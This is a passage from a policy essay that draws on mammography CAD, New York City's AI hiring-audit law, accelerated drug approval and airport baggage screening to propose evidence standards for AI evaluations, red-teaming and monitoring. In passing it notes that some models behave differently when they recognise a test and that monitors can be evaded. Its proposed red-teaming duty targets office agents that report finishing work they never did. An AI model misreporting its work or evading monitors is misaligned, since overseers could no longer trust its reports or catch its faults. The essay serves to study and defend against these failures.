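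Gerchick's larger collection looks worse, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Its figures are also less certain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The share of ratios below 0.8 could be 70% if all those applicants belonged to the group each ratio described, or 28% if they resembled the other applicants. At least one audit used invented applicants and scores from a random number generator.

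### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also phoned the city's helpline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) notes that the department received very few complaints. The failed calls may help to explain this, and applicants also seldom know that software has rejected them.

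All 32 companies had published audits, so the exercise did not reach the much larger group that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence for an agency that had hardly looked. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

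The fines were not much of a threat either. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. If an employer thought it had a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost would be

$547,500 × 1% = $5,475 a year

A lawyer might well advise a client to run that risk instead of publishing evidence of bias.

Nearly every clinic used CAD although it did little, while few employers visibly carried out the audit that Local Law 144 required. The premise about rewards helps to explain both outcomes. A clinic earned a $20 fee each time it used CAD, whereas an employer that posted a bad audit gained nothing and took on a legal risk. Even a small fee may change what organizations do more than a legal duty that nobody enforces.

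Before the law's audits began, nobody had counted which employers used hiring software or measured how its decisions differed by race and sex. Comparing outcomes before and after the law was therefore impossible from the start, even though the audits had not spread. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination or increased it. The city did not order a study of how hiring software affects employees until New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

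Some employers did change their practices. One told Wright's team that it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to for New York jobs. Avoiding the software might reduce discrimination or increase it, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to audit them.

Poor results have slowly begun to influence policy. The city's enforcement department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring software they use. Connecticut drew on New York's law but chose to require written notices instead of bias audits. Its law takes effect in October 2027 and allows courts and the state's human rights commission to consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test that New York never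 gave them. How much it improves testing will depend on whether judges consider the quality of the tests.

### Where AI differs from mammography

Cancer is common enough to count. It turns up in five or six of every 1,000 screening mammograms, so researchers following a large network of clinics can measure within a year how many cancers radiologists missed. An AI catastrophe is far too rare for that. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 1% chance of causing one each year, and that a safeguard would halve it. The formula from the oximeter example gives the size of study needed to detect the difference:

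7.85 × (0.01 + 0.005) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² = 4,710 years of company operation in each group

With three companies in each group, the study would take 1,570 years. A useless safeguard against catastrophe could therefore stay in use much longer than CAD. The lack of outcome evidence is also less damning than it was for CAD, because Medicare could have asked for a trial before paying for CAD, but nobody can run a trial of preventing catastrophes. Developers can count lesser harms and near misses, such as agents that enter other organisations' computers, and a monitor that fails to catch those should not be trusted much to catch anything worse.

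An AI evaluation can also be useful even when it doesn't directly prevent harm. A CAD mark can help only the radiologist reading that film. An accurate finding that a new model can break into well-defended computers is useful to governments, rival developers and the people who defend those computers, even if the developer releases the model anyway. This advantage over CAD depends on the finding reaching someone who can act on it, and a false all-clear can mislead just as many people.

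Rapid change makes AI safeguards harder to evaluate but gives developers more chances to reconsider them. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* describes an editorial by Christoph Lee and Joann Elmore, who want large studies of mammography AI that follow women for years. A five-year study may end after the software it tested is out of date. AI models can change within months, so a defender can nearly always reply that a bad result concerns an old version, as some of CAD's defenders did. But while a clinic that had spent $100,000 on a CAD machine had no regular occasion to reconsider it, an AI developer can review its tests with each new model and compare versions with and without a safeguard.

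Unlike clinics, developers can gain from a weak test. A radiologist had no reason to prefer software that missed cancers, but a developer about to release an expensive model has an obvious reason to prefer an evaluation the model will pass, especially if a bad result would delay the release or become public. The employers who paid for bias audits and kept them private faced a similar conflict. The outlook is therefore worse than it was for CAD, whose makers at least competed to find more cancers. Incidents give developers a reason to want stricter tests, but they usually come later, whereas a delay hurts the developer immediately.

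Some AI safety tools are easy to drop. A developer can delete a benchmark or turn off a monitor without scrapping any equipment, which should help it get rid of tools that don't work. That may not be enough, because clinics kept CAD even though, once they had paid for the machine, they could have stopped using it at little expense. For an AI company, the harder part may be explaining to a regulator, a customer or a jury why it removed a safety measure. A company under pressure to cut spending can also drop a useful tool just as easily as a useless one.

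Finally, criminals can learn to evade a monitor, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas tumours do not adapt to detection software. An AI tool that worked last year may no longer work, so AI tools need repeated testing more than CAD did. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, since a published list of what a monitor misses would help attackers, but this secrecy can also hide the failure of a monitor that misses nearly everything.

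### Is red-teaming safety theater?

Bruce Schneier, an American security writer, coined the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Safety theater extends the idea to safety tools that appear to protect people but don't reduce harm.

Schneier thought that security theater was sometimes justified. In a 2007 essay he described a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborns to prevent abductions. He put a baby's chance of being abducted at about 1 in 375,000 and suspected that the bracelets were mainly there to reassure mothers. He thought this was reasonable because it brought their exaggerated fear closer to the real risk. This defence fails when the danger is serious and the reassurance leads people to take less care.

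Feffer and colleagues made the charge against AI red-teaming. They examined the research literature and six exercises that companies and others had described publicly, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, what testers should attack or what should happen afterwards. The organisers had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found in only three of the six cases. Crowds of testers with little time tended to return to the harms that were easiest to produce, which may have left harder attacks untried. Yet a 2023 American executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times without settling such questions.

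Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk comes close to security theater. They could judge only what companies had disclosed, and they accepted that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. They objected to the reassurance that regulators and the public take from such a vague term.

*How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, largely accepts that complaint and attributes much of the problem to how people read the results. Red-teaming attempts to measure security and does not improve it, but people often hear "we will red-team this model" as a promise that the model will be safe. CSET suggests having testers also attack a version of the model without its safeguards. If they break both versions equally easily, the safeguards do very little. This would turn a vague exercise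 into a measurement with a comparison group, which early studies of CAD in screening often lacked.

Practitioners have also replied. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about whether red teaming is effective, and offers eight lessons and several case studies. Experience with that many products is good evidence that skilled testers keep finding flaws, but a company's own case studies cannot show how much harm the testing prevented. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as a small part of the solution and objects that testers focus too narrowly on technical flaws in the models.

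Others want to change who does the testing. In-house teams may know too much about the product, or be too alike, to think of everything that could go wrong. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes public exercises meant to fix this. One, held in 2024 with the American standards agency NIST, was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. They tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. Another, in Singapore, covered nine countries and their languages. A wider range of testers should find more kinds of faults, which answers part of Feffer's criticism. But finding more faults does not show whether developers fix them, or whether the fixes reduce harm.

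None of these replies proves that red-teaming reduces harm, but a critic who calls it theater needs some evidence that it fails to protect anyone. CAD in its first years was unproven but honestly presented. The FDA warned in its summary for MammoReader that the main result might be too high, and R2 later lowered the claim on its own label. In 2016, after the studies by Fenton and Lehman, a clinic that advertised CAD as a way to catch more cancers would have been much closer to theater.

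Until there is evidence either way, the best clue to whether a tool works is how the people behind it treat the chance that it doesn't. Gerchick and colleagues found a bias audit that used only test data and had a dashboard showing every result in green. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its software was "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. The journalist Hilke Schellmann makes a similar complaint about Local Law 144 itself in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*: "It looks like we're regulating AI, when, in reality, so few companies comply."

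Feffer and colleagues suggest questions that would make it harder to run a red-team exercise for show. Organisers should state beforehand which weakness they are looking for, how much risk they would accept and how they will judge success. Afterwards they should report what the exercise cost, who must fix the faults and how anyone will check the fixes. A developer that answered these questions, and delayed a release when the answers justified it, would not be red-teaming for show, though it might still be using an unproven tool.

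## Rules that would demand evidence before a tool is required

The questions that Feffer and colleagues put to red-teamers are advice that developers can ignore. An evidence gate is a rule that a tool must meet a stated standard of evidence before a government requires it, an insurer pays for it or people rely on it. Medicine has used such rules for decades, and two critics of CAD want insurers to apply one of them to newer medical software.

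Elmore and Lee (2022) drew four lessons from CAD in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, as described in AuntMinnie's *What lessons can be learned from mammography CAD?* Researchers should study how a program's output affects the doctor, including the effect of when it appears on the screen. Payment should depend on what happens to patients. Regulators should keep testing software after they clear it, for example on newly collected images. National legislation should settle who is liable when doctor and software miss a cancer.

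The lesson about payment applies most directly to CAD, because Medicare paid for each use whatever the result. UCLA Health quotes Elmore and Lee's demand that Medicare pay for "improved patient outcomes, not just improved technical performance in artificial settings." For mammography, the outcomes they suggest are fewer interval cancers and more detection of invasive cancers with a poor outlook. Such results take years, and even PRISM may be too small to show a fall in interval cancers. Elmore and Lee therefore propose that insurers pay provisionally while researchers gather evidence, and review the results periodically. Medicare has done this for some treatments since 2005, under the name "coverage with evidence development."

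### Payment while researchers gather evidence

Medicare normally pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary". If a treatment is promising but the evidence falls short, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, can cover it for patients in an approved study. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024) requires the study's sponsors to register the plan publicly, give a schedule, and agree beforehand how large a benefit would count as success. They must also measure an outcome that matters to patients, or a surrogate that earlier research has shown to predict it.

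These are good rules, but the programme has seldom led to a firm decision. CMS has used it 27 times and counts three topics that went on to ordinary national coverage. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, found that 6 of the 27 had ended by 2022, while others had run for up to 16 years. In four of the six, CMS dropped the research condition after 4 to 12 years. In the other two, it withdrew its national decision and let regional contractors choose whether to pay.

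Four of the programmes had no approved study or registry when Zeitler and colleagues counted. In 2011, for example, Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches on condition of research. Nobody set up a trial, and CMS gave up ten years later. Zeitler and colleagues blame the lack of a timetable, a clear funder and an agreed definition of success. Companies had reason to hesitate, since they could lose coverage if the results were bad. The 2024 rules address the timetable and the definition of success, and say that coverage "should be time-limited", but they still don't require anyone to pay for a study.

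The programme has been better at producing knowledge than decisions. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 116 approved studies, 32 were complete by July 2023 and 57 had reported some results. Those studies led to 556 articles, and clinical guidelines cited about a third of them. Some of that research might have been done without the programme.

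Patients can get the treatment only at hospitals that take part. USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare's Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* reports that rural patients make up 16.3% of discharges at hospitals that contribute to the programme's patient registries and 25.4% at other hospitals. The gap is unfair to rural patients, and it means researchers learn less about how the treatment works for them.

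CAD would probably have escaped this gate even if the programme had existed in 2001, because Congress had ordered Medicare to pay for it.

### Drugs approved before the final trial

The FDA has had a similar arrangement for drugs, called accelerated approval, since 1992. A company may sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure, such as the share of patients whose tumours shrink, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

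This process leads to a decision far more often than Medicare's. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, traced 166 FDA approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had become full approvals, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open, so about 80% had reached an outcome. This is probably because a drug company has the money to run a trial and could lose its product if it doesn't.

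Starting the confirmatory trial early also matters. Among the drugs that won full approval, the median wait was 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the first approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Part of that gap is the head start itself, but Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) point out in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that patients are also less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug without it. In 2022 federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials were behind schedule. Congress responded that year with a law that lets the FDA require a trial to be under way before approval, makes companies report progress every 180 days and speeds up withdrawals.

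Only three companies have ever contested a drug's withdrawal. Two of the drugs stayed on sale for 11 and 30 months after the FDA proposed to remove them. The third, under the new law, stayed on sale for seven months.

Even so, full approval can rest on weak evidence. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined showed that patients lived longer. In the others, the FDA accepted a different sign of benefit, sometimes another surrogate measure.

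The FDA has also declined to act on poor results. In 2016 it approved Sarepta's Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Key FDA staff thought the drug would need to raise a missing protein to about 10% of normal, but in trials it reached less than 1%. Sarepta did not deliver the confirmatory data on time and still sells the drug. Another Sarepta treatment, Elevidys, failed on the main measure of its confirmatory trial, and the FDA gave it full approval anyway for patients who could still walk. Families had made a serious argument that smaller improvements, such as getting up from the floor faster, mattered to them, but the trial was not designed to test those improvements. A rule that demands evidence needs an authority that will refuse people who badly want the product.

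### Screening programmes that wait for trials

The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers to withhold a screening programme until the evidence supports it. In March 2026, after a consultation that drew nearly 1,000 responses, it advised against screening all men for prostate cancer. It recommended a blood test every two years only for men aged 45 to 61 with a harmful variant of the BRCA2 gene and a family history of certain cancers, according to its *Minutes published of UK NSC March 2026 meeting* (2026). The committee left the question of screening other high-risk groups, including Black men, to further research such as TRANSFORM, a large British trial.

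Prominent politicians and campaigners had pressed for a wider programme. The BMJ's *Prostate cancer* (2026) reports that less than a week after the committee published this advice in late May, ministers gave TRANSFORM another £20 million to invite all eligible Black men in England aged 45 to 74. The pressure produced a larger trial instead of an untested programme. Prostate Cancer UK said in *No mass screening for prostate cancer* (2025) that it expected the first results within about two years. The committee is also keeping open the computer model behind its advice and will update it as the trial's results come in, according to its *UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open and under review* (2026).

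Waiting for evidence can do harm. Prostate Cancer Research's *Government Responds to Screening Advice* includes the charity's complaint that too many men at highest risk still have no access to screening. If TRANSFORM shows that screening saves lives, some men will have died because the programme came late, whereas a finding of more harm than good would mean the delay had spared others needless surgery.

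The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) describes how the United States ran a national demonstration project for mammography in the 1970s without a control group. Many statisticians had asked for randomised trials in women aged 40 to 50 instead, but the organisers refused. Later trials included younger women, but by then many medical bodies were already recommending the test. When an expert panel found in 1997 that there was too little evidence for routine screening of women in their forties, the Senate voted 98 to 0 to encourage the National Cancer Institute's advisers to reject that conclusion.

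By 2001 the two sides largely agreed that screening reduced breast cancer deaths among women in their forties by 16% to 18%. They disagreed about whether that benefit justified regularly screening 2,500 women to extend one life. More data could not settle this, so a rule that demands evidence before a tool is required has to state in advance how much benefit is enough.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

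Almost no airport screener will ever see a bomb, so screeners face an even lower base rate than radiologists do. Many airports therefore use software that inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require such software. It measures how well a person and a machine work together during an ordinary shift, which nobody routinely measured for CAD, but it doesn't determine whether airports should keep their X-ray machines.

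The weak point in the United States was the collection and analysis of results. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had such a system but was not using it, and knew little about how well its screeners found weapons, according to *Airport Passenger Screening*, a report to Congress. The TSA later required airports to send in their results, but an audit quoted by HSToday found these reports incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The auditors (GAO, 2016) told the TSA to collect the full results and analyse them nationally, and it agreed.

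The other difficulty is realism. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that some inserted images contain visual flaws or show implausible situations, which could reduce their value. A screener who learns to recognise the flaws will score well on fake bombs without getting better at finding real ones.

### Applying the gates to AI tools

Planted faults are the easiest method to adapt to AI. Engineers can build a known fault into some copies of a model, mix them with copies that lack it, and ask an evaluator or red team to identify the faulty ones. The results show how often testers detect faulty models and how often they wrongly flag sound ones, which are the two rates in Kaur's formula. Planted sessions can measure the same rates for a monitoring tool and its reviewers. As at airports, the results should go automatically to whoever judges the tool, and the faults have to be realistic. A fault that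 engineers trained into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

California could use the same test to decide who may work as an auditor, admitting firms to its register only if they find a set share of planted faults. A new firm with skilled testers could then qualify as easily as an established one.

Phased introduction, in which a randomly chosen group of users gets a tool first, suits monitoring tools and the fixes that follow red-teaming. It doesn't suit an evaluation that decides whether to release a model, because that decision applies to all users at once. A regulator could start the requirement at different times for different developers, but comparing half a dozen companies would provide little evidence of whether the evaluation works.

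Pass marks that the developer registers in advance are more useful for evaluations. Kaur recommends that, before any decision about release, developers register the harms to look for, the rate the test should be able to detect and the rule for deciding. Otherwise a developer with an expensive model ready to release can look at the score first and then decide that it is good enough. Kaur also wants independent bodies to hold test questions that developers have not seen, because models eventually do well on any public set of questions.

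A registry that linked each incident to the model's earlier tests would show whether test results predict incidents. If it held 50 incidents and tests had detected the fault behind 20 of them, the tests would have a sensitivity of 40%. The registry would also have to include warnings that no incident followed, to show how many were false alarms, and record which faults the developer had fixed. Otherwise, the most useful warnings, those that led developers to fix a fault before it caused an incident, would be counted as false alarms.

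Finally, a duty needs an expiry date and someone with the power to end it. Medicare's experiments with new ways of paying doctors and hospitals are a useful model because the people who want an experiment to succeed can't expand it on their own. The health secretary can expand one only after an evaluation, and only if Medicare's Chief Actuary certifies the result, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments Regarding New and Existing Payment Models*.

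| Gate | Evaluations | Red-teaming | Monitoring | Very rare harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for faults that testers can imagine |
| Phased introduction | Poor fit | Yes, for the fixes | Yes | No |
| Pass marks registered in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes, for planted sessions | For what a model can do, not for how often it does harm |
| Incidents linked to earlier tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, to count missed cases | Only through near misses |
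| Auditors accredited by performance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for faults that testers can imagine |
| Expiry date and a named authority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the decision rests on judgement |

A gate that depends on counting harms cannot work when the harms are very rare. Kaur considers a tester who can send 100,000 independent requests and wants a clean result to double the odds that the model is the safer of two candidates, one of which does half as much harm as the other. Even that is impossible if the more harmful candidate's harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For harms this rare, Kaur asks developers to admit that clean results cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence they rely on.

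Nobody can supply outcome evidence for a safeguard against engineered pandemics, so a regulator who insisted on it would never require one. A fairer standard would accept weaker evidence. The developer could show that the safeguard stops attempts planted to test it, that staff respond to its alerts, and that a false alarm does little harm. The developer could also test whether its model has the dangerous ability at all, and check that test by running it on a model known to have the ability.

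### The objection to waiting for proof

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding a high standard of evidence can do damage. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. A demand for proof also favours action on harms that are familiar or easy to measure. And AI companies hold much of the evidence, so they can prolong the delay by keeping it private.

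Their history is right, but it mostly concerns evidence that a danger exists, while the dispute over CAD was about whether a remedy worked. Nobody doubted that breast cancer kills, and people could have taken the disease seriously while asking whether the software helped. Likewise, a legislator can believe that AI is dangerous and still want to know whether red-teaming makes it safer.

Opponents of regulation can also exploit that distinction by accepting that the danger is real and then objecting to every remedy as unproven. The answer depends on who carries the burden of proof. A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has some evidence that the drug works, but an AI developer in the United States can generally release a model without proving it safe. If lawmakers demanded proof only for safeguards, they would hold the safeguards to a higher standard than the models.

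Casper and colleagues propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, though they start from the value of evidence rather than the danger of waiting for it. They argue that policy should follow evidence and also help to create it. Their suggestions include encouraging tests before release, requiring more disclosure, tracking harm after release and protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith.

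Disclosure alone would not have exposed the problem with CAD. Even if every clinic had published its recall rate and the number of cancers it found, researchers would still have needed similar clinics without CAD for comparison. So a rule meant to produce evidence about a tool should also keep some users without it for a while, where that is safe.

### Useless tools and delayed ones

Researchers have estimated the effects of both kinds of mistake for cancer drugs. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 178,708 Medicare patients who received drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that, compared with waiting for the final trials, early access gave these patients 76,164 extra years of life and cost Medicare $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained.

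But 17% of the patients took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn, and fewer than half received one that lengthened survival. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the years of life gained. A regulator who could have identified those three in advance would have approved them at once and made most of the others wait. No regulator could do that reliably, which is the argument for approving drugs provisionally and checking them afterwards.

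The same choice for an AI safety tool can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose a tool costs $2 million a year to use and has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it prevents $10 million of harm a year. A study that takes two years and costs $1 million would show which is true. Over ten years, the three policies give these results:

| Policy | If the tool works | If it is useless | Average, at a 30% chance |
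|---|---|---|---|
| Require it permanently, with no study | $80 million gained | $20 million lost | $10.0 million gained |
| Wait two years for the study | $63 million gained | $1 million lost | $18.2 million gained |
| Require it for two years during the study | $79 million gained | $5 million lost | $20.2 million gained |

The provisional requirement does best here because the tool is worth trying even before anyone knows whether it works. Its expected benefit during the study is 30% of $10 million, or $3 million a year, against a cost of $2 million. Waiting would be better if the chance of success were below 20%, and a permanent requirement would be better if it were above about 94%, because the study would then cost more than it was worth.

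All this assumes that the authority really does end the duty when the study finds no benefit. If it doesn't, a useless tool costs another $2 million in each of the remaining eight years. The provisional policy is ahead of waiting by only $2 million on average, so a fairly small risk of failing to stop would cancel its lead:

$2 million ÷ (70% × $16 million) = 18%

Waiting for evidence is the better policy if a requirement to use a useless tool has more than about an 18% chance of staying in force after a study shows the tool doesn't work. Medicare had closed only 6 of its 27 programmes by 2022, and although some of the others were recent, an agency with that record should be slow to impose anything provisionally. The calculation also leaves out the harm from false reassurance, which could lead a developer to drop a better precaution in favour of a useless tool.

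### A provisional duty to red-team

A workable duty would begin with a harm that happens often enough to measure and is mild enough to study. For example, AI agents that do office work sometimes report finishing a job they have not done, such as backing up files. Suppose this happens in 1 task in 1,000. Suppose also that a state requires five developers to have outside testers red-team their agents for this failure, and to fix what the testers find.

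| Part of the duty | What the law would say |
|---|---|
| Claim to be tested | Red-teaming and the fixes that follow cut false reports by at least a quarter |
| Measure | The share of sampled tasks in which the agent reports work that its activity log shows it did not do |
| Comparison | For three months after release, a random half of customer accounts get the agent with the fixes and half get it without |
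| Sample | 250,000 tasks in each half, one per account, with 50,000 from each developer |
| Review date | 18 months after the duty starts |
| Expiry | 24 months after the duty starts, unless a named regulator renews it |

The sample size comes from the formula used for the oximeter trial. To detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.075%, the study needs

7.85 × (0.001 + 0.00075) ÷ (0.001 − 0.00075)² = about 220,000 tasks in each group

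and 250,000 leaves a margin. Taking one task per account keeps the results independent, since a customer who sees one false report may well see another. A program can compare each report with the log, and people who don't know which version they are looking at can check the mismatches.

Before the main study, each team of testers would have to qualify by examining 40 agents, 20 of them with a planted fault. The team would have to identify at least 16 of the faulty agents and wrongly flag no more than 2 of the others. A team that found exactly 16 could be 95% confident of finding at least about 60% of such faults. Without this step, a poor result in the main study might only reflect the testers' lack of skill.

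The law would also fix the decision in advance. The regulator renews the duty if the whole 95% range for the effect shows a reduction, and ends it if the range rules out a cut of a quarter. With 250 false reports in the group without the fixes, possible results would lead to these decisions:

| False reports in the group with the fixes | Estimated effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 24% fewer (range: 8% to 37% fewer) | Renew |
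| 215 | 14% fewer (range: 28% fewer to 3% more) | Extend once, for a year, and collect a second sample |
| 240 | 4% fewer (range: 20% fewer to 15% more) | End |

This study would have about a 90% chance of ending the duty if red-teaming did nothing, and about an 85% chance of keeping it if red-teaming cut false reports by exactly a quarter.

Some faults would be too serious to leave in place for half the customers, so developers would fix them for everyone at once. The study would then leave out some of the most valuable work and understate what red-teaming achieves. The regulator should count these fixes separately and publish the count with the main result.

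Developers who dislike the duty would also have a reason to make it fail, by repairing faults badly or sending in their data late. The outside testers should therefore retest each fix before the comparison starts. An unconditional expiry date would reward delay, so the duty should continue, at the developer's expense, for any developer that withholds its data. If the regulator fails to carry out the study, the duty should lapse on the date in the law.
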